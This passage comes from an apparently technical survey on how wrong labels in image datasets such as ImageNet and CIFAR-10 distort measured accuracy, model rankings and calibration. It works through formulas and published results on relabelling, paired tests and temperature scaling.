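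Outside researchers can do little about this. JFT-300M is not public, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that other groups cannot know exactly which Instagram images the study used. Microsoft released Clickture, but according to the dataset's web page (Microsoft, *Clickture*, 2014), it is no longer available because of policies on keeping user data. Privacy is a good reason to withdraw search logs, but withdrawing them also prevents anyone else from auditing the labels.

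### The case for using them anyway

The strongest argument for behaviour-inferred labels is their quantity. Mahajan and colleagues found that multiplying the number of images by a given factor raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount, although the gains began to slow beyond a billion images. Nobody could pay people to label that many. Microsoft (2014) described its click data as "noisy (but free)", and such data can be worth using for pretraining, especially if a smaller set of clean labels is available afterwards.

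Labels inferred from clicks are also more up to date. ImageNet's class list is fixed, whereas users search for new products, games and celebrities as soon as they appear. Bai and colleagues built a dataset of 2.5 million images in 1,000 popular categories and trained their network within a week. The meaning of a query can also change quickly, and clicks from that period would reflect the change. Hua and colleagues give the example of "Oscar", which could be a person's name or a film but probably refers to the awards during the week of the ceremony.

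Click data also covers what people search for much better than a list of nouns does. Hua and colleagues report that ImageNet's labels match only 0.01% of the distinct queries in Clickture. For training a product that ranks images for such queries, click labels may be more useful, despite their bias, than accurate labels made for a different task.

That argument is weaker if the product is meant to show people the most relevant images, not just the ones they will click. Microsoft's competition separated relevance from clicks by giving contestants raw clicks for training and scoring their systems against human judgements. Of the 39 valid entries, 21 did better than random guessing.

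## What label errors do to measured accuracy

A system scored against clicks gets credit for predicting clicks, whether or not the images are relevant. Any test set with wrong labels has a milder version of this problem, because repeating a wrong label counts as correct and giving the right answer for that image counts as an error. The effect on measured accuracy depends on how many labels are wrong and what the classifier predicts for those images.

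### From original to corrected accuracy

Original accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels shipped with the test set. Corrected accuracy is the share that match the labels after human correction. Suppose that every image has exactly one right label and that a share r of the shipped labels is wrong. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled images. On the mislabelled images, let c be the share for which it gives the right class and w the share for which it repeats the wrong label. Then:

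original accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r × w

corrected accuracy = (1 − r) × a + r × c

The first term is the same in both lines, so subtracting leaves:

corrected − original = r × (c − w)

For example, if 60 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, r is 6%. A classifier might predict the right class for 30 of those images, the wrong label for 12 and a third class for 18. Correcting the labels raises its measured accuracy by 0.06 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 1.8 percentage points. The other 18 predictions make no difference, since they are wrong either way. A classifier that predicts the wrong label more often than the right class will lose accuracy when the labels are corrected.

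If scoring accepts any correct label, a classifier's measured accuracy can also rise on multi-label images whose original label was correct. This gain is added to r × (c − w).

### The ceiling of 1 − r

A classifier that is always right never repeats a wrong label, so its original accuracy is 1 − r. If a classifier scores higher than that, it must have repeated wrong labels on a share of the test set at least as large as the difference.

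Some classifiers exceed this ceiling. In the 625 ImageNet classes that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, 4,317 of the 31,250 original labels were wrong, including those of 1,345 images that show no ImageNet class. That puts the ceiling at 86.2%, but EVA-02 scored 90.13% on the original labels, so it must have repeated the wrong label on at least 3.9% of the images, or about 1,230. With 1,000 classes to choose from, it is very unlikely to have done this by chance. Either it had learned the labellers' habits from the training set, or some of the "wrong" labels were right and the new annotators were mistaken, or, most probably, both.

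A score below the ceiling doesn't mean that a classifier avoids wrong labels. In the complete ReImageNet, the relabelled validation set, 4,150 of the 48,114 images that show some ImageNet class had a wrong original label. The ceiling for these images is 91.37%, and EVA-02's original accuracy is 91.33%. But EVA-02 also makes mistakes on correctly labelled images, so it must have made up for them elsewhere. The counts below come from the accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report:

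| Original label | Images | EVA-02 right by the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the only right one | 28,685 | 27,799 |
| Right, but others are too | 15,279 | 14,772 |
| Wrong | 4,150 | 1,396 |

EVA-02 matched the original label on 43,943 images. The first two rows account for at most 42,571 of these matches, assuming it named the officially labelled object in all 14,772 images in the second row. The other 1,370 or so must be wrong labels that it repeated. It was right on about a third of the mislabelled images and repeated the wrong label on at least another third.

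The true number is probably much higher, because EVA-02 can't have picked the official object every time. The results of Kisel and colleagues give an exact count for the 625 classes. EVA-02 was correct by the original labels on 90.13% of images and by both sets of labels on 84.37%, a difference of 5.76 percentage points, or 1,800 images. Their scoring accepts any answer for an image that shows no ImageNet class, so all 1,800 must be images that do show one but had the wrong label, which EVA-02 repeated. EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on 61% of the 2,972 images mislabelled in this way and named a right class for only 28%.

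### Random errors and systematic errors

If labels are flipped at random, a classifier rarely repeats a wrong one. Suppose there are k classes and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong classes. A classifier with corrected accuracy A can match a flipped label only when its own answer is wrong, and then only one time in k − 1. Its original accuracy is therefore:

(1 − r) × A + r × (1 − A) / (k − 1)

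Collecting the terms that contain A gives:

A × (1 − r × k / (k − 1)) + r / (k − 1)

The last term is the same for every classifier, so the gap between two classifiers is multiplied by 1 − rk/(k − 1). This factor is positive when r is below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten classes. Below that rate, random flips leave the better classifier ahead, apart from chance variation in a finite test set.

Systematic errors can do more damage because one classifier may repeat them more often than another. Correcting the labels changes the accuracy gap between two classifiers by r times the difference between their values of c − w. Since c − w lies between −1 and 1, the gap can change by at most 2r.

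The next table compares two test sets with ten classes each. One has 0.5% wrong labels, about the rate that the 2021 audit found in CIFAR-10, and the other has 38%, about the rate for Clothing1M's labels from sellers' text. Classifier A has a corrected accuracy of 95%, and classifier B has 93%.

| | r = 0.5% | r = 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, 1 − r | 99.5% | 62.0% |
| A's original accuracy, random flips | 94.5% | 59.1% |
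| B's original accuracy, random flips | 92.5% | 58.0% |
| A's lead, random flips | 1.99 points | 1.16 points |
| A's lead, worst systematic errors | 1.0 point | −12 points |

In the worst case, B makes as many of its mistakes as possible by repeating wrong labels, while A gets every mislabelled image right. At 38% noise, B then matches all the correct labels and the wrong labels on another 7% of images, for an original accuracy of 69%, and A scores 57%. At 0.5% noise, A stays ahead even in this case. Researchers can therefore ignore CIFAR-10's label errors when two classifiers differ by more than about a point, but on a test set labelled from sellers' text, label errors could reverse a lead of a few points.

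Real label errors have reversed the order of some models on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the original and corrected labels, and 4 of the 45 pairs changed order. In all four, a model that uses ImageNet's training labels scored higher on the original labels, and a version of SigLIP, which matches pictures to text, scored higher on the corrected ones. EfficientNetV2, for example, beat the larger SigLIP 2 by 87.07% to 86.74% on the original labels but lost by 88.23% to 88.99% on the corrected ones.

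SigLIP 2 was already ahead, by 94.23% to 93.79%, on images whose original label is the only correct one. EfficientNetV2's original lead must therefore have come from the other images, where it matched the official label on about 285 more images than SigLIP 2 did. In some of these matches, EfficientNetV2 repeated the official label's mistake. In others, several labels were correct and EfficientNetV2 gave the one that happened to be official.

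### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

Even with perfect labels, a small lead may be due to chance. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images and another makes 170. The usual 95% intervals for their error rates, 2.00% ± 0.28 and 1.70% ± 0.26, overlap. Yadav and Bottou point out that these intervals are too pessimistic for a comparison, because both classifiers were tested on the same images. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't help determine which is better.

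Their paired test uses only the images on which exactly one classifier fails. Let n₁₂ be the number that the first gets wrong and the second gets right, and n₂₁ the reverse. The first classifier is worse, with 95% confidence, if:

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

In their example, n₁₂ is 40 and n₂₁ is 10. The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of about 12, so the second classifier is clearly better, even though the intervals overlap.

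Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% error probability by the number of comparisons. Yadav and Bottou calculate that the conclusion in the example would still hold if it were one of 4,545 comparisons. By contrast, the interval for the first classifier's error rate would have widened to 2% ± 0.5 after only 50 experiments. Reusing a test set therefore makes absolute error rates unreliable much sooner than rankings. Their results on the lost MNIST digits are consistent with this. Error rates were somewhat higher than on the official test set, but the nearest-neighbour method worked best with the same number of neighbours on both.

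Yadav and Bottou add that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to call one classifier worse than another. This requires the other classifier to make no errors that the first avoids, and even then it relies on an approximation that is poor for such small counts. If the classifiers were equally good, all four disagreements would favour a given one with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, which is slightly too high for 95% confidence, though five disagreements would be enough.

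Random label noise makes the test less sensitive. If 38% of the labels in the example were flipped at random across ten classes, the expected lead would fall from 30 images to about 17. The result would usually still pass a single test, but if it were one of many comparisons, it would pass only if there were fewer than 40 of them, instead of up to 4,545.

The test can't detect systematic label errors because it treats every label as right. MNIST's test set has about 15 doubtful labels, and a classifier could gain a lead of four errors just by repeating some of them. A lead of 30 would disappear after correction only if the leading classifier had repeated all 15 wrong labels and the other had been right on all 15. A very small p-value shows that one classifier matches the labels better, but the researcher still has to compare the size of the lead with the number of wrong labels.

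### The 2021 ranking study

After auditing ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues tested whether the audit's corrections change how models rank. They took 34 networks already trained on ImageNet from the software libraries PyTorch and Keras. They replaced the labels of 1,428 validation images for which crowd workers had agreed on a new label. They left out another 1,488 images whose original label the workers had rejected without agreeing on a replacement, and kept the other 47,084 labels as they were.

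The order of the 34 networks hardly changed, but it changed a lot on the 1,428 corrected images alone. The table also includes each network's accuracy on the whole validation set, taken from Northcutt (2019), *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models*.

| Network | Whole set, original labels | 1,428 images, original labels | 1,428 images, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 80.8% | 19.6% (1st) | 66.3% (29th) |
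| Xception (Keras) | 77.2% | 17.7% (2nd) | 68.3% (24th) |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 75.1% | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 70.4% | 14.9% (9th) | 66.8% (28th) |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 68.4% | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 54.5% | 11.1% (31st) | 59.0% (34th) |

NASNet repeats the wrong label most often, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, least often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the pattern of labelling errors more fully, or that researchers chose the large networks' designs partly by how well they matched the original labels.

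The models' overall order stays the same after correction because the 1,428 images are only 2.9% of those scored. By the formula for the gap, correcting their labels raises ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.029 × (82.4 − 6.5), or 2.2 points, and NASNet's by 1.4. NASNet's lead of about 12 points therefore shrinks by less than one point.

To simulate noisier data, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. A network's corrected accuracy is then a weighted average of its accuracy on the two kinds of image. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy once mislabelled images make up about 9% of the test set, although ResNet-50 still scores higher on the original labels.

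The crossing depends on which ResNet-50 is meant, because the Keras version in this benchmark is much less accurate than the PyTorch one. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images can be estimated from the whole-set results by assuming that each network matches the 1,488 excluded labels as rarely as the 1,428 corrected ones. This gives 72.2% for ResNet-18, 73.8% for the Keras ResNet-50 and 78.9% for the PyTorch one. If N is the share of mislabelled images, ResNet-18 and the Keras version are level when:

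N × (82.4 − 66.8) = (1 − N) × (73.8 − 72.2)

The solution is N = 1.6 / 17.2, or about 9%, which agrees with the published crossing. The same calculation for the PyTorch version gives about 43%. The striking result therefore seems to come from comparing ResNet-18 with a weak version of ResNet-50. Northcutt had already noted that ResNets did better in PyTorch than in Keras and that Keras's published accuracies could not be reproduced.

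Raising the share of wrong labels from 2.9% to 9% requires removing about 69% of the correctly labelled images. The remaining images have a higher share of the kind of wrong labels that the audit found in ImageNet. A dataset with 9% careless mistakes could have no crossing.

The same study tested 13 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a similar reversal, with the small VGG-11 first on the corrected labels. But only 18 images had corrected labels. VGG-11 was right on 12 of them and the larger VGG-19 on 7, a difference of only five images, and this pair was picked out from many possible pairs. On the 1,428 ImageNet images, VGG-19 was slightly better than VGG-11.

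### Did a model's choice of images cause the reversal?

The 1,428 images are not a random sample of ImageNet's mistakes. Confident learning flagged an image only if a network gave another class a much higher probability than the labelled one, and the replacement label was that network's first choice. The flagging network would therefore score 0% on these images with the original labels and 100% with the corrected ones, regardless of its overall accuracy. Other networks that make similar predictions would also score well on the corrected labels, while a network that often repeats the wrong labels or makes different mistakes from the flagging network would score lower.

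Northcutt and colleagues list a ResNet-50 as the network used for flagging. Neither ResNet-50 in their comparison scores 0% and 100%, so the flags apparently came from a different set of weights. The results still show signs of this selection effect. Among the PyTorch ResNets, corrected accuracy is 82.4% with 18 layers, then 72.6%, 73.7%, 72.0% and 70.5% with 34, 50, 101 and 152. If small size protected a network from learning wrong labels, accuracy should fall more steadily as layers are added. ResNet-18 scores so much higher than the others that it may simply be more similar to the flagging network, though nobody seems to have checked.

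The software library also matters. The 12 highest-ranked networks on the corrected labels all come from PyTorch, while NASNet, which fell furthest, comes from Keras. Seven designs appear in both libraries, and the PyTorch version scored higher for six of them. Size can't explain these differences, because both versions have the same design. The Keras versions of those six were also less accurate on the whole validation set, so they may just have worked less well in general.

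Northcutt and colleagues varied how many of the five workers had to agree on a correction, and the reversal remained at every setting. This tests the workers' reliability, but not the effect of having the same network propose every correction.

ReImageNet is a better test of whether stronger networks are worse at recognising mislabelled images. Its annotators saw models' suggestions, but they labelled every image from scratch, not just images selected by a model. The four models that use ImageNet's training labels have original accuracies from 86.5% to 91.3%, yet each is right on about 34% of the 4,150 mislabelled images, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. This result doesn't support a reversal, but it doesn't rule one out over a wider range of accuracies, because none of the four models is as weak as ResNet-18.

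Accuracy is also very different. All 34 networks in the 2021 study were right on more than half of the 1,428 images. Flagging evidently selected mistakes that networks easily detect and left out those they tend to repeat.

The results of Kisel and colleagues show how often different models repeat wrong labels on images that people chose. The last two columns, calculated as for EVA-02 above, are shares of the 2,972 mislabelled images that show an ImageNet class.

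| Model | Original accuracy | Repeats the wrong label | Names a right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 58% | 29% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.3% | 55% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2, larger version | 84.1% | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 38% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 29% | 40% |

Among the top three supervised models, the more accurate ones repeat more wrong labels, which matches one part of the 2021 finding. But all three name a correct class about equally often, so there is no sign that the most accurate model is worse at recognising these images.

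Some of the repeated labels may not be mistakes. If an annotator rejected a correct label, an accurate model would tend to give that label too. This may partly explain why even GPT-4o, which had no obvious reason to learn ImageNet's labelling patterns, gives the rejected label for 38% of the images.

EVA-02 leads GPT-4o by 13.7 points under the original labels and by 7.7 under the new ones. Wrong labels account for about 3 points of this change. On the 9.5% of images with wrong labels, EVA-02 matches the wrong label more often than the correct one, by 32 percentage points, while GPT-4o matches the two about equally often. The other 3 points come from accepting any of several right answers for an image, and any answer at all where no ImageNet class is present.

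### Test sets made of failures

As classifiers improve, wrong labels make up more of their remaining errors. A classifier with original accuracy Ã is marked wrong on a share 1 − Ã of all images, and on a share r × (1 − w) because the label is wrong and it gave a different answer. The share of its "errors" that fall on wrong labels is therefore:

r × (1 − w) / (1 − Ã)

Label errors account for a larger share of a classifier's measured mistakes as its accuracy rises, because it makes fewer mistakes in total. Among the 66 supervised classifiers that Guo tested on ImageNet, this share rises from 18% for AlexNet to 42% for the most accurate one.

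Label errors are a problem for researchers who build hard test sets by keeping the images that existing models get wrong. They want unusual views and half-hidden objects, but a wrong label also makes every good model fail. If a share π of all labels is wrong, and the filter keeps a share s of the wrongly labelled images and a share f of all images, then the share of wrong labels among the kept images is π × s / f.

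Of the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% are mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. About a fifth of the wrongly labelled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. By the older ReaL labels, 69% of the 1,892 images are mislabelled.

Another 26% of the images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier may have failed by naming the wrong one. Only 11% were hard in the intended sense, meaning that they were correctly labelled and showed a single object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised.

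Among the images that classifiers get wrong, the share of wrong labels rises as the filter gets stricter. A single ResNet-50 fails on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those are mislabelled. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. A curve fitted to these results predicted this share for two other families of models with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. The curve was less accurate on new images from ImageNet-V2, where it predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers would be mislabelled and a human relabelling found 67%.

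Even in a very clean dataset, mislabelled images can make up a large share of those that good classifiers miss. In CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of test labels contradict the most common human vote. Guo trained eight simple classifiers on the features of existing ImageNet networks and checked which test images they missed. The strictest filters built from these classifiers left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these were mislabelled, for example 7 of 13. With so few images the exact share is very uncertain (a 95% interval for 7 of 13 runs from about 25% to 81%), but it is far above 0.8%. The share is high because good classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image. Some of the images the filters left may be correctly labelled thumbnails that confuse both people and networks.

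ImageNet-Hard is a published benchmark built this way. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, misclassified each of the benchmark's 10,980 images in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched most of those to their ReImageNet labels. For 32% of the matched images, none of the benchmark's accepted answers is correct. ImageNet-Hard's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, and they estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

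The rankings changed little despite the many wrong labels. Guo rescored 103 models on the ImageNet half, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so about 3% to 4% of pairs of models swapped places. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

The best model's accuracy barely changed either, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It gained credit for 26% of the answers that had counted as errors and lost it for 13% of those that had counted as correct. In the formula, r was large but c and w were nearly equal. If the original labels are accepted alongside the new ones, the model appears to improve by 8 points, because it keeps its credit for repeating wrong labels.

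Label errors affect comparisons between types of model more. Guo fitted a line that predicts a supervised classifier's score on ImageNet-Hard from its accuracy on ImageNet. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, models that match pictures to text scored an average of 12.5 points below this line with the original answers, and 8.4 points below it when ReImageNet's classes also counted as correct. Part of their apparent weakness on hard images therefore came from being marked against wrong labels.

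Checking the labels after filtering can fix much of this. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both ReaL and ReImageNet confirm as showing only the labelled class. Another 36 models averaged 44% accuracy on these 444 images, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on the full validation set. The confirmed images are still hard, but there are few of them, and only 41 remain if the filter requires all 66 classifiers to fail.

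## What label errors do to measured calibration

A classifier's accuracy does not show which of its predictions to trust. Most networks also give a probability for every class, and the probability of the class they choose is their confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the network is right. A hospital could accept a network's confident predictions and send the rest to a doctor, but only if the network is well calibrated. Researchers measure calibration against the same labels as accuracy, so wrong labels distort both.

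### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its predictions with confidence p are right with probability p. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. A finite test set has too few predictions at each exact value to check this, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

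calibration error = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of images in bin m, and n is the total. This is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Confidence range | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 150 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.032 |

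The calibration error is 0.046. The classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, and taking absolute values stops these gaps from cancelling. Underconfidence and overconfidence can still cancel within a bin, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out. If a bin contains 100 predictions with confidence 0.70, all correct, and 100 with confidence 0.98, of which 68 are correct, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.84 and its measured error is zero.

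### A well-calibrated model scored on wrong labels

Wrong test labels change the measured accuracy in each bin but not the confidence. For random label errors, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) applies the previous section's formula to each bin separately. If A is the true accuracy in the bin, r is the share of wrong labels and k is the number of classes, the measured accuracy is (1 − r) × A + r × (1 − A) / (k − 1).

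Suppose a model has 99% confidence in each prediction and is right 99% of the time. With ten classes and 5% wrong labels, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 / 9, or 94.06%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks almost five points overconfident. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from earlier sections, treating all errors as random.

| Share of test labels wrong | Classes | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
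|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15%, as in MNIST | 10 | 98.85% | 0.15 points |
| 0.54%, as in CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.47% | 0.53 points |
| 5% | 10 | 94.06% | 4.94 points |
| 38.5%, as in Clothing1M's sellers' text | 14 | 60.91% | 38.09 points |

The CIFAR-10 label error rate comes from the audit by Northcutt and colleagues. The half-point effect of these label errors is larger than the chance variation in 10,000 images, which is about 0.2 points either way at this accuracy, but small compared with the calibration errors of many current models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports calibration errors on ImageNet of 9.4% for ConvNeXt and 3.8% for a Vision Transformer, which a standard correction reduced to 1.6% and 2.1%.

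ImageNet's own label errors affect measured calibration more. If the 9% to 12% of labels that are plainly wrong were wrong at random, they could make a confident, well-calibrated model look overconfident by about 9 to 12 points. The effect is smaller for models trained on ImageNet's labels, because they repeat many of the errors. The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues raised the measured accuracy of four such models by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. The models' confidence stayed the same, so the difference between average confidence and accuracy changed by the same amount.

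Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the time were overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and other recent models are underconfident on ImageNet. If corrected labels raised ConvNeXt's accuracy, the model would look more underconfident. After standard recalibration, a shift of one point would be large compared with the remaining calibration error of 1.6%. Small differences between recalibrated ImageNet models may therefore be due more to the labels than to the models.

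### The same noise in training and testing

A network can also learn the noise in its training labels. Suppose random flips make 20% of the labels wrong in a dataset with ten classes. Of the pictures that clearly show a frog, 80% have the label "frog", so the best prediction of the label is 80% "frog" and about 2% for each other class. A network that learns these probabilities will match 80% of equally noisy test labels and look perfectly calibrated. Against the true labels, it is right nearly every time, so its 80% confidence is about 20 points too low.

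Systematic errors can also hide overconfidence. In Clothing1M, sellers called 67% of hoodies "hoodie" but 62% of sweaters "knitwear". A network that recognised every garment and used these proportions as its confidences would appear calibrated when measured against the sellers' labels. Measured against the manual labels, it would be underconfident on hoodies and overconfident on sweaters, which it would always call "knitwear", with 62% confidence. Over all 14 classes, its average confidence would be about 64% and its true accuracy 94.5%.

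Real networks do not always learn these proportions. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. If it also memorises wrong labels, it may become overconfident despite the noise.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a text classifier. The table shows what happened when the researchers added errors to its training labels:

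| Added label errors | Average confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, between easily confused classes | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% random label errors, the measured calibration error is slightly lower than without them, but the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident, which the calibration error alone does not show. Each noisy setting was run only once. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the label errors on training from their effect on a later adjustment of the model's confidence, because the labels for both came from the same noisy file.

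### Temperature scaling with noisy validation labels

That adjustment was temperature scaling, the standard correction in the ImageNet results above. A network first computes a score z for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that changing the temperature does not affect accuracy, because the highest score remains the highest. Researchers choose the temperature that makes the labels in a separate validation set most probable.

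Errors in the validation labels distort the temperature fitted to them. Suppose a model is 99% confident and correct 99% of the time, and its top score leads each of the nine others by 6.79. If 5% of the validation labels are randomly wrong, the best temperature is about 1.37, which reduces the lead to 4.96 and the confidence to 94%. The model then appears perfectly calibrated when measured against the noisy labels, but it is actually five points underconfident. At CIFAR-10's error rate, the temperature would be 1.07 and the model would be about half a point underconfident.

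Penso found that temperature scaling on noisy labels can leave a network worse calibrated than before. His remedy is to estimate the true accuracy in each bin by solving the formula for A:

A = (measured accuracy − r / (k − 1)) / (1 − r − r / (k − 1))

In the example, the corrected accuracy is (0.9406 − 0.0056) / 0.9444, or 99%. He then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to this accuracy. This is easier than finding the mislabelled images, because it requires only the average effect of the noise in each bin. In tests on medical images, the results were comparable to those with clean validation labels.

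The correction needs a good estimate of the noise rate. It also assumes that, once the true class is known, the network's prediction gives no further information about which wrong label an image has. ImageNet models violate this assumption when they repeat wrong labels. In an extreme case, a network could match 99% of the labels, including all of the 5% that are wrong. Its true accuracy would be 94%, but the formula would estimate it at more than 100%, which Penso's method caps at 100%. The correction would then make the network more overconfident.

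Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimate label noise from several people's labels for the same items. Their method covers two-class tasks and assumes that people make mistakes independently, at rates that depend only on the true class. They show that collecting more items does not generally remove the bias from noisy labels, and that a majority vote need not remove it either. In one experiment, they simulated two to four unreliable annotators for four tabular datasets. The table gives average calibration errors measured against the original labels.

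| Dataset | Before recalibration | Temperature from noisy labels | Temperature from corrected labels | Separate correction per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 19.1% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Temperature scaling with uncorrected labels made calibration worse on every dataset. Correcting the labels helped, but on MEPS the result was still worse than no recalibration. With corrected labels, adjusting each confidence bin separately worked much better than using a single temperature (last column).

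These simulated annotators fit the method's assumptions. As a harder test, Hanada and Futami used the real crowd labels in CIFAR-10N to recalibrate a model that separates animals from vehicles. Without noise correction, recalibration improved calibration when measured against the crowd labels but worsened it when measured against the original labels. The correction reversed both changes. Using two broad classes probably made the test easier than the full ten-class task, since confusing an automobile with a truck no longer counts as an error.

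### Training on human vote shares

A correct label can still omit how much people disagree about an image. If 30% of people call a blurry cat a dog, the image is still labelled only "cat", and training pushes a network towards 100% confidence in that label. A calibration test with one label per image also misses this disagreement. If a network gives 100 images a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70 right, the test cannot show whether people would disagree about all 100 or whether the network misclassified 30 clear ones.

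Training on CIFAR-10H's vote shares instead of the ordinary labels changed the networks' confidence as well as their accuracy. Peterson and colleagues trained each network ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the images each time. The networks trained on vote shares were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. The cross-entropy penalty fell from about 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 training images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the least similar test images.

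In a second experiment, they first trained the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 ordinary training images and then fine-tuned them on the test images in several ways. The table gives one ResNet's cross-entropy (lower is better) on images left out of fine-tuning and on CIFAR-10.1, the later set of similar pictures.

| Labels for fine-tuning | Against human votes | Against CIFAR-10 labels | Against CIFAR-10.1 labels |
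|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary labels | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Blends of two images and their labels | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Average votes for the class | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Vote shares for the image | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| A vote drawn at random in each training pass | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Votes on individual images were best for predicting other people's votes, but their advantage on ordinary labels is less clear. On CIFAR-10.1, blending pairs of images, which requires no votes, did better than using vote shares, and using randomly drawn votes did better than both.

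Peterson and colleagues did not report calibration error. Lower cross-entropy can come from better calibration or better recognition, so these results are only indirect evidence about calibration. The lower confidence on wrong answers suggests that part of the gain came from reducing overconfidence.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that vote shares are the correct training target because persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity. This argument is more convincing for experts with time to think than for CIFAR-10H's workers, who spent under five seconds per picture.

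### Is the majority label the right standard?

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object to measuring calibration against majority labels. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every item, and a model predicts exactly these shares. Its first choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. This gives it a calibration error of 40 percentage points, which it could reduce only by misstating how much people disagree.

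In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A perfect predictor of the vote shares has a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model, has an error of 0.14, and temperature scaling lowers this to 0.03. By this measure, the rescaled model is much better calibrated than the perfect predictor.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing predictions with human votes item by item. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between each class's predicted probability and its share of the human votes. The perfect predictor scores zero, and temperature scaling lowers RoBERTa's average only from 0.26 to 0.22. They also find that temperature scaling produces fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

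ChaosNLI is an extreme case because its builders selected sentences on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. In CIFAR-10H, by contrast, about 95% of votes match the original label, so a model that predicted the vote shares perfectly would have a calibration error of only about 5% when scored against majority labels.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep the familiar calibration error but score each prediction against a randomly drawn human vote, averaging over 100 draws. In the 60-to-40 example, the model is then right 60% of the time and has no calibration error, which answers the objection. Because this measure covers only the probability of the model's first choice, Tao and colleagues also compare the full set of predicted probabilities with the vote shares.

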